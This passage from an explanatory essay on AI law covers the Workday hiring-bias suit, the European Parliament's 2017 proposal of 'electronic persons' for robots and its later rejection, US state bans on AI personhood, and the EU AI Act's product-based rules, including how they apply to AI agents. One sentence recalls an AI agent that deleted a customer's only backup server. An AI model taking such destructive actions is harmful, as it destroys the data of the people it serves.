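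The contract rules leave out the vendor. Under the 1999 Act, responsibility falls on the user of a program, which here would be the employer. Mobley's argument uses agency law to hold the vendor responsible too, but it works only where a statute extends an employer's duties to its agents, so it would not help the bakery.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from practices that merely have a worse effect on older people, according to the news site HR Dive. The court disagreed, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June it had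 also allowed claims under California's employment law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer chooses which features to switch on and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent.

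This argument has some force, because how much recruiters delegate depends on how they use the software's rankings. They delegate little of the decision if they read every application, and almost all of it if they never open the low-ranked ones. If Lin accepts the argument, individuals could still sue Workday as an agent, but suing on behalf of millions would be much harder. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact anyone's agent.

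## Electronic persons: the European Parliament's 2017 proposal and the laws against it

American contract law and the United Nations model law treat a program as its user's tool, however independently it acts. Members of the European Parliament doubted that this would work for robots that learn. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February, they asked the European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws, to study several ways of paying for the harm such robots cause. One option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would be responsible for the damage themselves. The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

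### The case for a new legal category

MEPs set out their reasoning in recitals Z to AI, part of the lettered preamble to their requests. They observed that some robots could now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", which made them more like agents than earlier machines were. They defined a robot's autonomy as its ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. They called this a purely technological quality, so their argument did not depend on robots being conscious. It ran as follows:

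1. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool of its maker, owner or user (recital AB).
2. Existing rules cover harm that someone can trace to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it (recital AD).
3. A robot that learns from its own experience will behave in ways that nobody can foresee (recital AI).
4. When such a robot decides for itself, the traditional rules will not identify who must pay (recital AF).
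5. Lawmakers therefore have to ask whether robots fit an existing legal category or need a new one (recital AC).

The fourth step does not follow from the second and third. Recital AD also acknowledged that makers, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on whether they could foresee it. Many European countries make a dog's keeper pay for a bite even if nobody could have predicted it. Unforeseeable behaviour leaves a gap in liability only where the law requires fault, and a legislature can fill that gap by making the robot's operator strictly liable.

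MEPs responded to this in recital AH by writing that the Union's 1985 product liability directive could cover only manufacturing defects. That reading was too narrow, because the directive treated a product as defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect, so a bad design could also count as a defect. MEPs correctly pointed out that victims had to prove the defect and its link to the damage, but a legislature can ease that burden without changing who the defendant is.

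The third step is also weaker than it looks. In the earlier example of the AI agent that deleted a customer's only backup, nobody could have predicted which server it would delete, but its developers could have predicted that an agent with permission to delete servers might delete the wrong one.

MEPs also argued that traditional contract rules did not apply to machines that choose trading partners and negotiate terms. But the American statute on electronic agents already required the user to pay.

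### How the draft changed in committee

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting the text. Her first version, dated 31 May 2016, was bolder. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, wrote that autonomy called for rules on how a machine itself could be held "partly or entirely" responsible. She asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or something new. The final resolution contains neither passage, and other provisions changed too:

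| Subject | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission should evaluate whether to use strict liability or to hold liable whoever is able to reduce the risk |
| Effect of greater autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
| Compensation fund | Pays victims, and can also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services | Pays victims |
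| Electronic persons | A status with "specific rights and obligations" | A possible status "in the long run", with responsibility for damage but no mention of rights |

The most important change concerned autonomy. Under the draft, a company could have reduced its own liability by building a robot that learned more and acted more independently. Paragraph 56 of the resolution reversed this and added that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The paragraph makes the trainer more responsible as the robot becomes more autonomous, but it also says that skills from training should not be confused with skills the robot learns by itself. It is therefore unclear whether a delivery robot that picks up a dangerous habit from other traffic has a trainer at all.

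Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee made these changes before the full Parliament debated the text. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) already contained the final wording on both trainers and electronic persons. The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). Delvaux had written that the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation but also hold the robot's money. In one careless edit, the committee deleted the second half of the sentence but kept the "not only", which remains in the resolution.

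In an October 2016 study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans urged it to resist calls for "a legal personality based on science fiction". She also warned that the choice of liability rules could decide whether the market for autonomous robots succeeded.

### What Parliament asked for

Parliament wanted a Union-wide register of advanced robots in categories that needed one, and suggested that a new European agency might run it. Makers or owners would have to insure some robots, much as drivers insure cars, and a fund would pay where there was no insurance. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damaged property. Makers and owners who contributed to the fund or took out joint insurance might have their own liability limited. Parliament listed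 electronic persons last, in paragraph 59(f).

An annex described the law that Parliament wanted the Commission to propose. It included the register, the insurance and the fund, but not electronic persons, so Parliament had asked only for a study of legal personality.

Much of the resolution treated robots as products. Parliament wanted them to be tested, certified and approved for the market in a single member state, with authorities monitoring the market afterwards. Its proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support" but made the ability to learn optional. The agent that deleted the backup existed only as software, so it probably would not have counted as a smart robot, let alone an electronic person.

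### The annexed licences

The annex also contained a "licence for designers" and a "licence for users", which, despite their names, were lists of advice and ethical rules. Designers should build in privacy protection and "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", make a robot's decisions possible to reconstruct, and ensure that people can tell it is a robot. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent. The user licence also grants permission to use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", which is in effect a promise about the robot's safety.

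Neither document named an authority that could issue, refuse or revoke a licence, and neither required an exam or an application. The closest thing to a permit was advice that designers obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. These committees could withdraw approval from unethical research, but they were meant to supervise studies, not the sale of robots. The accompanying code of conduct for engineers was voluntary and specified that humans, not robots, were the responsible agents. Both licences were addressed to people, so Parliament was not proposing to license robots the way governments license drivers.

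Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, thought the code of conduct was the most important recommendation. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), he called it a great shame that most press reports of the committee's vote had led with personhood.

### The debate and the vote

MEPs debated the report on 15 February 2017 (transcript in European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok*, 2017). Delvaux opened by saying that robots were not human and that nobody proposed treating them as human. Several members still attacked the idea of electronic persons. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called it "pure science fiction". Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech conservative, objected that European law had recognised only natural and legal persons for two thousand years, and said that a third kind needed much more discussion.

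The more practical objection was that makers and owners would escape liability. Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right ENF group, predicted that this would please powerful lobbies. Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian Democrat, made the same point and had tabled amendments against the new status. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green who supported the report, insisted that a natural or legal person must stand behind every decision a robot makes. The objection applies more to Delvaux's first draft than to the text they were considering, which already made humans responsible for the time being. But paragraph 59(f) did not settle whether an electronic person would be liable alongside its maker and owner or in place of them.

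Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, replied for the Commission that the Union already had laws that applied to robots, including those on machinery and general product safety. The Commission was also evaluating the product liability directive in light of new technology. He promised wider consultation before any decision on legislation and did not take up the idea of electronic persons.

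Delvaux ended by repeating that the report asked only for a study. She said she was surprised that a parliament would refuse to discuss ideas that scholars were already publishing in books.

The paragraph survived the vote the next day, but sources disagree on the count for the resolution. A press release from the European Parliament (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) give 396 in favour and 123 against, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in its procedure database, gives 451 in favour and 138 against, with 20 abstentions. The first count is more likely to be right because both reports appeared within a day of the vote, although the news agency may have relied on the press release. The resolution had a large majority on either count. Delvaux was still disappointed, because a "coalition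 of the right" had removed other parts of her report, including its call to consider a basic income.

### The experts' open letter

In April 2018 experts attacked the idea in an open letter to the Commission. Agence Europe reported that 162 of them had signed it. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that science fiction had distorted its view of robots.

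The signatories also considered three models of legal personhood for robots. A robot with the status of a human would acquire rights, such as those to dignity and pay, that would conflict with human rights. A robot with the status of a company would need people to represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages assets for another's benefit, would need a human trustee. Under the last two models, a human would still make decisions for the robot, so its supposed independence would not justify the new status.

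Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences. The annex supports her account of the request. Her reply does not address the experts' point about companies and trusts, which applies even to a robot with no human rights. The Commission's AI strategy, published twelve days after her statement, did not propose electronic persons.

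### Where a robot's money would come from

Defenders of electronic persons reply that companies are legal persons too. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, made the comparison during the debate. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member of the same group, defended electronic personhood in the explanations of vote published by the European Parliament (2017). He saw it as a way to compensate victims when nobody could fully attribute the harm to a human.

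The comparison is a good answer to the claim that only humans can be legal persons. Legislatures gave companies personality for practical reasons, so that a business could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits even as its shareholders changed. José Bové, a French Green, observed in the debate that the law of persons had so far covered only humans and groups of humans. That is mostly true, but past practice does not explain why legislatures should stop there.

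Funding is a bigger problem for the comparison with companies. A company can compensate people from its shareholders' capital and its own earnings. Delvaux's draft would have given robots something similar by letting a robot's fund collect payments for the robot's work. But under the resolution, the money would have come from the maker, programmer, owner or user.

Suppose a warehouse robot destroys goods worth €200,000 and its fund holds €50,000. If only the robot is liable, the owner of the goods loses €150,000. If the warehouse company must pay the rest, the owner of the goods could have sued that company without the robot being a legal person. An insurer might cover the whole loss, but a legislature can require insurance whether or not the robot is a legal person. Making the robot a legal person doesn't increase what the owner of the goods receives in any of these cases, and in the first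 it greatly reduces it.

Injured people would have had more protection than owners of damaged property. Under paragraph 52, the law could not limit compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a robot had caused it. But if a robot with €50,000 owed an injured worker €200,000, a human or a company would again have to pay the remaining €150,000.

Letting robots keep their earnings would make them less dependent on contributions. It would also take income away from their owners, so a legislature would have to decide how much each robot could keep and who would manage the money. A new robot could injure someone before it had saved anything. A separate fund could protect the money from the owner's other creditors if the owner went bankrupt, but compulsory insurance gives victims similar protection.

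The Commission's expert group on liability came to much the same conclusion in November 2019. It thought that even the harm caused by fully autonomous systems could generally be attributed to risks created by existing people or companies. Where it could not, new laws directed at individuals would work better than a new kind of legal person. Electronic persons would need their own funds, which would in effect cap liability. Victims would then try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the robot, as creditors sometimes do with the owners of a company. The group preferred strict liability for whoever controls the risk, for example when a robot operates in a public place and could cause serious harm.

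### Parliament changes its mind

Parliament rejected legal personality for AI on 20 October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability. The rapporteur, Axel Voss, was a German Christian Democrat who had supported Delvaux's report in 2017 and warned that the legal system was unprepared for algorithms that replace human skills. Parliament's membership had changed in the 2019 elections, and Delvaux was no longer an MEP.

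Parliament now considered legal personality unnecessary because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. This contradicted the fourth step of the 2017 argument, because it meant that somebody could usually be held liable. Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems, keeping one of the 2017 remedies but dropping the electronic person. The AI Act and the revised product liability directive, both of 2024, also place their duties on people and organisations rather than on AI systems.

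### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids public bodies from granting or recognising the personhood of AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water.

These lists suggest that the sponsors were more worried about rights for nature than about robots. The laws would have made sense without AI, because campaigners in several countries had sought legal personality for rivers and lakes so that someone could sue on their behalf, and some in Utah wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

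As introduced in 2025, an Ohio bill by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, would declare AI systems incapable of sentience and prevent them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Claggett feared that an AI system could otherwise acquire the powers of a spouse, such as control over a person's finances or medical decisions. A 2026 proposal in Kentucky would also deny AI legal personality.

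Denying AI systems personhood does not by itself determine who pays for the harm they cause. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot without any such law, and a court in Idaho or Utah would still need ordinary liability rules to decide whether a system's developer or its user is liable. The Ohio bill would also make people and companies responsible for harm caused by their AI systems.

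The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers could also matter more than its ban on personhood. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing company law already lets software act much like a legal person. Someone would set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. Other lawyers dispute that a company can survive without members. If Bayern is right, the software could control property and make contracts through the company, and a law that only denied personhood to AI would not prevent this.

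## How the European Commission came to regulate AI as a product

The European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI in June 2018, sixteen months after the European Parliament asked it to study electronic persons. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which puts some AI systems through much the same procedure as lifts and toys. The fullest record of the decision is the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), in which staff compared several possible laws but did not compare product law with licensing, agency or a law on activities. Any account of why the Commission chose product law therefore relies partly on inference.

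### From ethics guidelines to a White Paper

The Commission's experts began by publishing ethics guidelines in April 2019, which set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and privacy. More than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on these requirements, but the guidelines were not legally binding.

The group's policy recommendations followed on 26 June 2019, according to COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, whose founders contributed to the report, lists advice to base new rules on risk and to avoid giving AI systems legal personality. The Commission's advisers had therefore rejected legal personality, the most radical alternative to product law, before the Commission published any plan for legislation.

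Gabriele Mazzini, the official who led the drafting, told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that the Commission decided to regulate AI in 2019. In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a document that invites comments on possible laws. It identified several gaps in product-safety law:

- The law covered software inside a product, but it was unclear whether it covered most software sold separately.
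- It did not cover services, so AI that a bank or hospital used to serve its customers generally fell outside it.
- It dealt mainly with risks present at the time of sale, although updates and learning could create new ones.
- It made the producer responsible, which left doubt about who was responsible if someone else added AI later.

The Commission responded to the gap in services by extending product law to the software behind the service. A recruitment agency would still provide a service, but the maker of the software that ranked its candidates would have to assess and mark the program before selling it. The Commission could instead have proposed safety rules for services, which would have regulated what banks, hospitals and recruiters do with AI.

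### The options and the one the Commission chose

Commission staff compared five options with a baseline of no new law on AI:

| Option | What the EU would do | Staff's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Let providers that met certain requirements display a "Trustworthy AI" label | Few providers might join, and businesses would gain no legal certainty |
| Sector-by-sector rules | Pass or amend separate laws for risky uses, such as recruitment and deepfakes | Definitions and duties could conflict, and the laws could take a long time |
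| Binding rules for high-risk AI | Pass one law with requirements for high-risk uses and bans on a few practices | Effective, with costs limited to the uses that needed rules |
| Binding rules for high-risk AI, with codes of conduct | Add voluntary codes for other AI systems | Preferred |
| Binding rules for all AI | Apply the same requirements to every system | Much higher costs for little extra benefit |

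In the public consultation on the White Paper, about 42.5% of respondents favoured limiting binding rules to high-risk AI, and 30.6% had doubts. Small businesses were more favourable to the limit, while most civil society organisations that took a position opposed it.

A voluntary label for lower-risk AI was more popular. Half the respondents thought it would be useful, and ministries in 14 member states had asked for one. Commission staff preferred codes of conduct, partly because people might confuse a label with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry. By then the staff were treating the CE mark as a settled part of the scheme and adapting other ideas to it.

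The five options differed in whether the rules would be voluntary or binding, how they would define AI, what they would require, and who would enforce them. The options did not set out different legal categories for AI, such as product, activity or licensed agent. Separate laws for each sector might have categorized AI differently, but Commission staff expected the duties on providers to resemble those under the label scheme.

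### Licences, activities and agents

According to the passage on discarded options, the staff ruled out no option at the outset. A table lists narrower choices that they rejected, such as defining AI as machine learning only, letting each provider decide whether its system was high-risk, and requiring an outside body to assess every high-risk system. Neither the table nor the main options include a licence to develop or supply AI, a law centred on AI activities, or agent status for AI.

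The rule closest to a licence covered remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. Anyone wanting to use such a system in a public place, where the law allowed it, would first need an authority's permission. That permission would cover using the system in particular circumstances, not building or selling it.

Commission staff considered and rejected an alternative that was closer to regulating AI as an activity. Under it, only AI systems that affected safety would have gone through a product assessment. For systems that threatened fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, providers would have supplied documents and information, and the organisations using the systems would have had more extensive duties to manage the risks. The rules for a hiring tool would then have focused more on how an employer used it than on its condition when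 it was sold.

The European Commission rejected this for two reasons. Design decisions largely determine whether a system respects people's rights, and existing law already required users, but not always producers, to respect those rights. These are good reasons for giving producers new duties, since an employer can't easily correct a model that another company trained, but they are weaker reasons for not giving employers more duties as well, because the law could have done both.

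The impact assessment also refers to an AI system as an "intelligent agent", a term that the staff took from an OECD report. The report describes such an agent as having sensors that collect data, a program that processes the data, and actuators that change the surroundings. This is the computer scientist's meaning of "agent", which could cover even a thermostat. It does not imply that the system represents anyone, so the Commission could use the term and still propose product rules without contradicting itself.

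The staff recognised that AI could act with little human intervention and change in unexpected ways. They responded with requirements for human oversight, documentation and monitoring. They left the question of whether the operator should pay for harm regardless of fault to a separate proposal on liability.

### How a CV-screening tool reaches the market

The AI Act takes most of its procedure from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product-safety laws. Until 1985, European product laws often contained detailed technical specifications. That year the EU introduced an approach in which a law sets broad "essential requirements" and European standards bodies work out the technical details. In 2008 the EU added common rules for assessing products and policing the market. The system now covers more than 20 sectors, including toys, medical devices and radio equipment.

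Suppose a software company develops a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Under the scheme in the Act, it would go through these steps:

1. **Intended purpose.** The company specifies that the tool is for ranking job applicants. The assessment covers this purpose, not everything a buyer might do with the software.
2. **Risk class.** The company checks the purpose against the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment. The final Act exempts some tools with minor roles, but not those that profile people, as a CV-ranking tool does.
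3. **Requirements.** The company must meet requirements on data, record-keeping, information for buyers, human oversight, accuracy and security. It might have to check whether the hiring decisions used in training were biased against women, and design the tool so that a recruiter can understand and override a ranking.
4. **Conformity assessment.** The company checks its own quality controls and technical documents against the requirements. No outside body has to examine this kind of tool.
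5. **CE marking.** The company signs a declaration that the tool complies, adds a digital CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It can then sell the tool throughout the Union.
6. **Market surveillance.** The company monitors how the tool performs and reports serious incidents. National authorities can demand documents, order the company to fix or withdraw the tool, and impose fines.

At the third step, the company can follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Authorities then presume the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may choose another method, but it must show that it works.

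The CE mark on a CV-screening tool is the company's own statement that it has followed the law, not an official approval. The Commission's staff defended self-assessment by arguing that the industry was innovative and that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI. They expected inspections after sale to catch companies that assessed themselves badly. That depends on authorities having enough experts of their own, which is uncertain if experts are scarce.

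The rules are stricter when AI is a safety component of a machine or medical device that already needs an outside assessment. The assessor checks the AI at the same time.

### What the Commission expected compliance to cost

The European Commission estimated that a provider would spend at most about €10,000 per system to meet the requirements for data, documentation and information. Careful companies already did some of this work, so the Commission's staff reduced the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000 by 2025. They assumed that an average system cost €170,000 to develop, which makes the extra cost about 4%, although they put it at 4–5%.

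They also expected high-risk systems to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. On that assumption, the requirements would cost a total of between €100 million and €500 million in 2025, compared with about €3 billion if the rules covered all AI.

The figure of €6,000 to €7,000 leaves out several expenses. A company that did not already test its system properly could spend about €10,700 more on accuracy and robustness. An outside review of the documents, where required, would add €3,000 to €7,500. The three items in the estimate also exclude setting up a quality management system, which every provider of a high-risk system needs. For a small company with one product, the true cost could be considerably higher.

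Commission staff estimated that each organisation using a high-risk system could also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, about a tenth of one employee's time. If 20 employers bought the CV-screening tool and each needed that much oversight, they would together spend €100,000 to €160,000 a year. On the Commission's figures, a law that puts most duties on the maker could therefore cost the maker's customers far more than the maker.

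### Why the Commission used product law

One common explanation is the EU's limited power to legislate. The EU can act only where its treaties allow, and the treaties give it no general power over AI. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws so that the single market works. Commission staff based most of the proposal on this article and used the EU's power over data protection for the limits on police use of biometric identification.

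Mazzini gave a similar reason in an interview with IESE Business School, saying that the Commission wanted common rules so that AI products and systems could circulate freely, with minimum standards that people could trust. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen objected that the draft Act was justified mainly on market grounds, even though its aims included protecting human rights.

To use Article 114, the European Commission had to show that differing national laws were likely to create obstacles to trade. In 2020 it had little evidence of this. Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and a German advisory commission had recommended five levels of regulation. These were early signs of divergence, but none yet stopped a company from selling AI across borders.

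Article 114 explains why the Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole Union, but not why those rules treated AI as a product. The article covers services as well as goods. In 2020 the Commission used it to propose the Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms behave, and a law requiring many cryptocurrency businesses to obtain authorisation. The Commission could therefore have used Article 114 to propose regulating AI as an activity, or even licensing it.

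A better explanation is that the New Legislative Framework already existed. *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (Mazzini and Bagni, 2023) says that the drafters followed the logic of this "well-known" framework, and that the EU had used it for years to regulate products, including medical devices that contain AI.

The Commission also had a practical reason to use the framework for AI inside machines and medical devices. Makers of these products already went through the framework's assessments, and a completely different procedure for the AI would have made them repeat much of the work. Once the Commission had decided on one law for all sectors, it was convenient to put software such as the CV-screening tool through a similar procedure. This was more convenient for the drafters than for the software companies, many of which had never assessed a product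 in this way.

Makers of machines and medical devices were familiar with CE marking, but makers of hiring software generally were not. This weakens the explanation that the Commission chose product law because industry already knew the system. Mazzini and Bagni's article uses the word "well-known", but this is slight evidence of industry's familiarity, since it may mean well known to lawyers and officials. The consultation does suggest that businesses liked being able to assess their own systems, as CE marking often allows. They preferred this to an outside assessment, though their first choice was a combination of checks before and after sale.

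The drafters' place in the Commission does not explain why they chose product law for AI. European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a short biography, places him in DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and credits him with co-writing both the White Paper and the proposal. A different department, responsible for industry, looked after the New Legislative Framework. DG CNECT also prepared the Digital Services Act, so its staff knew how to write a law about services.

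The Commission's decision to keep liability rules out of the AI Act was probably a result of treating AI as a product rather than a cause, since a licensing law could also have left compensation to separate rules. Commission staff described the separation as the EU's longstanding approach to product legislation. They planned to propose the AI Act first and the liability rules some months later, which allowed them to finish the Act without deciding who should pay when a system caused harm.

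Mazzini himself has since told Spence that the Act was "perhaps too broad" and that sector-specific rules could have reduced the burden on small makers of hiring software, if regulators had coordinated their work. Such rules would be close to the sector-by-sector option that the Commission rejected. He also blamed Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, for adding obligations and complexity during the negotiations. He did not say that treating AI as a product was a mistake.

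### Can a product assessment protect fundamental rights?

The Act's critics have mostly accepted that product rules can make a machine safer, but they doubt that the same rules can protect people from discrimination or unfair decisions.

The legal scholars Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the law as a hybrid of product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if the structural differences between the two traditions are ignored. They explain the difficulty partly by path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep using the methods they already have. This supports the view that the Commission chose the New Legislative Framework largely because it already existed.

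The CV-screening tool shows how the traditions differ. An engineer can test whether a toaster's casing gets too hot, and the result applies in every kitchen. Whether a ranking discriminates unlawfully depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons, so the company that makes the tool cannot settle all these questions before sale. For example, a test of physical strength might be justified for firefighters but not for accountants.

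The Commission replies that the Act adds to equality law rather than replacing it. An applicant can still bring a discrimination claim against an employer, but only after the harm has happened and only if the applicant suspects discrimination. Checking the training data before sale could prevent the same bias from reaching thousands of applicants. This is a convincing defence of some product rules, but it does not show that a company's assessment of its own tool is enough.

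In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that relying on standards would leave much of the rule-making to private standards bodies, where the people affected by AI have little influence. The European Commission had argued that experts could update standards more easily than Parliament and the Council could amend a law. It also wanted the power to add new uses to the high-risk list. The final Act kept both the standards and this power, but the Commission can add uses only within areas already on the list.

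This flexibility is useful for technical matters, such as how to measure a model's accuracy or protect it from hackers, but it is harder to defend for questions of fairness. Suppose the CV-screening tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants for interview. Whether that gap is acceptable is a political and legal judgement, and experts on a standards committee have no special authority to make it.

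The Commission also expected many of the standards to be ready within three or four years of its 2021 proposal. Mazzini later told Spence that without standards, small companies might struggle with the requirements. Until a standard exists, the maker of the CV-screening tool has to work out for itself what a broad requirement such as "appropriate" human oversight means.

Lilian Edwards, a law professor, made a more basic objection in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. She argued that AI is neither a product nor a one-off service, because several organisations shape a system over its life and its effects depend on where they use it. She also pointed out that the draft gave almost no rights to the people AI affects. For example, it offered job applicants no way to challenge a CV-screening tool, because they were neither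 its provider nor its buyer.

Parliament and the Council partly addressed Edwards's criticisms in the final Act. Anyone can now complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, and people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, to explain the system's role. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its work, and the Act itself provides no compensation. Edwards's point that several organisations shape a system still applies, although the Act gives deployers some duties.

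### What the employer has to do

The 2021 proposal called organisations that use AI professionally "users", and the final Act calls them deployers. An employer that buys the CV-screening tool must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the tool works;
- assign human oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any data it controls and feeds into the tool are relevant and sufficiently representative;
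- keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell applicants that it is using the tool to make or help make decisions about them;
- stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the tool presents a serious risk.

These duties last as long as the employer uses the tool, so this part of the Act regulates an activity. But the employer does not need permission to start using it, and most of the duties depend on the provider's instructions.

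An employer can also become a provider. If it buys a program for sorting customer emails and uses it to rank job applicants, it has changed the program's intended purpose to a high-risk one and must take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The rule stops companies from avoiding the Act by selling or buying a tool under a harmless description, but it could surprise an employer that thinks of itself as an ordinary customer.

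The Act's bans depart further from product law, because they forbid certain uses however well the system works, and passing a conformity assessment cannot make those uses lawful. For example, an employer generally may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Parliament pressed for this ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Mazzini thinks it is too rigid, while Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the forbidden practices as a group are ill-defined.

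The final Act also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Commission had rejected this idea in 2021. Its staff thought the assessment unnecessary because data protection law already required a similar one in many cases. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using the CV-screening tool does not have to carry out the assessment.

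## How the AI Act's product rules apply to agents and to systems that change

A CV-screening tool has one stated use, and its maker can assess it for that use before selling it. Companies now also buy AI agents that take on almost any office task, keep notes on earlier work and act without asking. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them, although it calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reach the same conclusion by checking each element of the definition of an AI system. Those elements include autonomy and outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", which fit an agent that sends emails and changes files.

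The Act's strictest rules, those for high-risk systems, do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The Act's original bans and its chapter on general-purpose models already apply.

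Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting those rules, although an agent meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This rewards companies for leaving an old design alone. Companies that update their agents every few weeks will probably lose the exemption early.

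### When the user supplies the purpose

A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose a software company sells an agent "for everyday office work", and a furniture maker tells it to read 200 job applications and choose ten people to interview. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so somebody must carry out the provider's duties, but the furniture maker gave the agent this purpose.

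For some time it was unclear whether a provider could avoid these duties by describing its product in general terms. The European Commission took a strict view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers advertise their products for recruitment and other listed uses. If the software company's website shows the agent shortlisting candidates, the company is the provider of a high-risk system.

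If the software company has consistently excluded recruitment, the furniture maker becomes the provider, like the employer that used an email-sorting program to rank applicants. A single typed instruction has made it responsible for assessing and documenting software that another company built.

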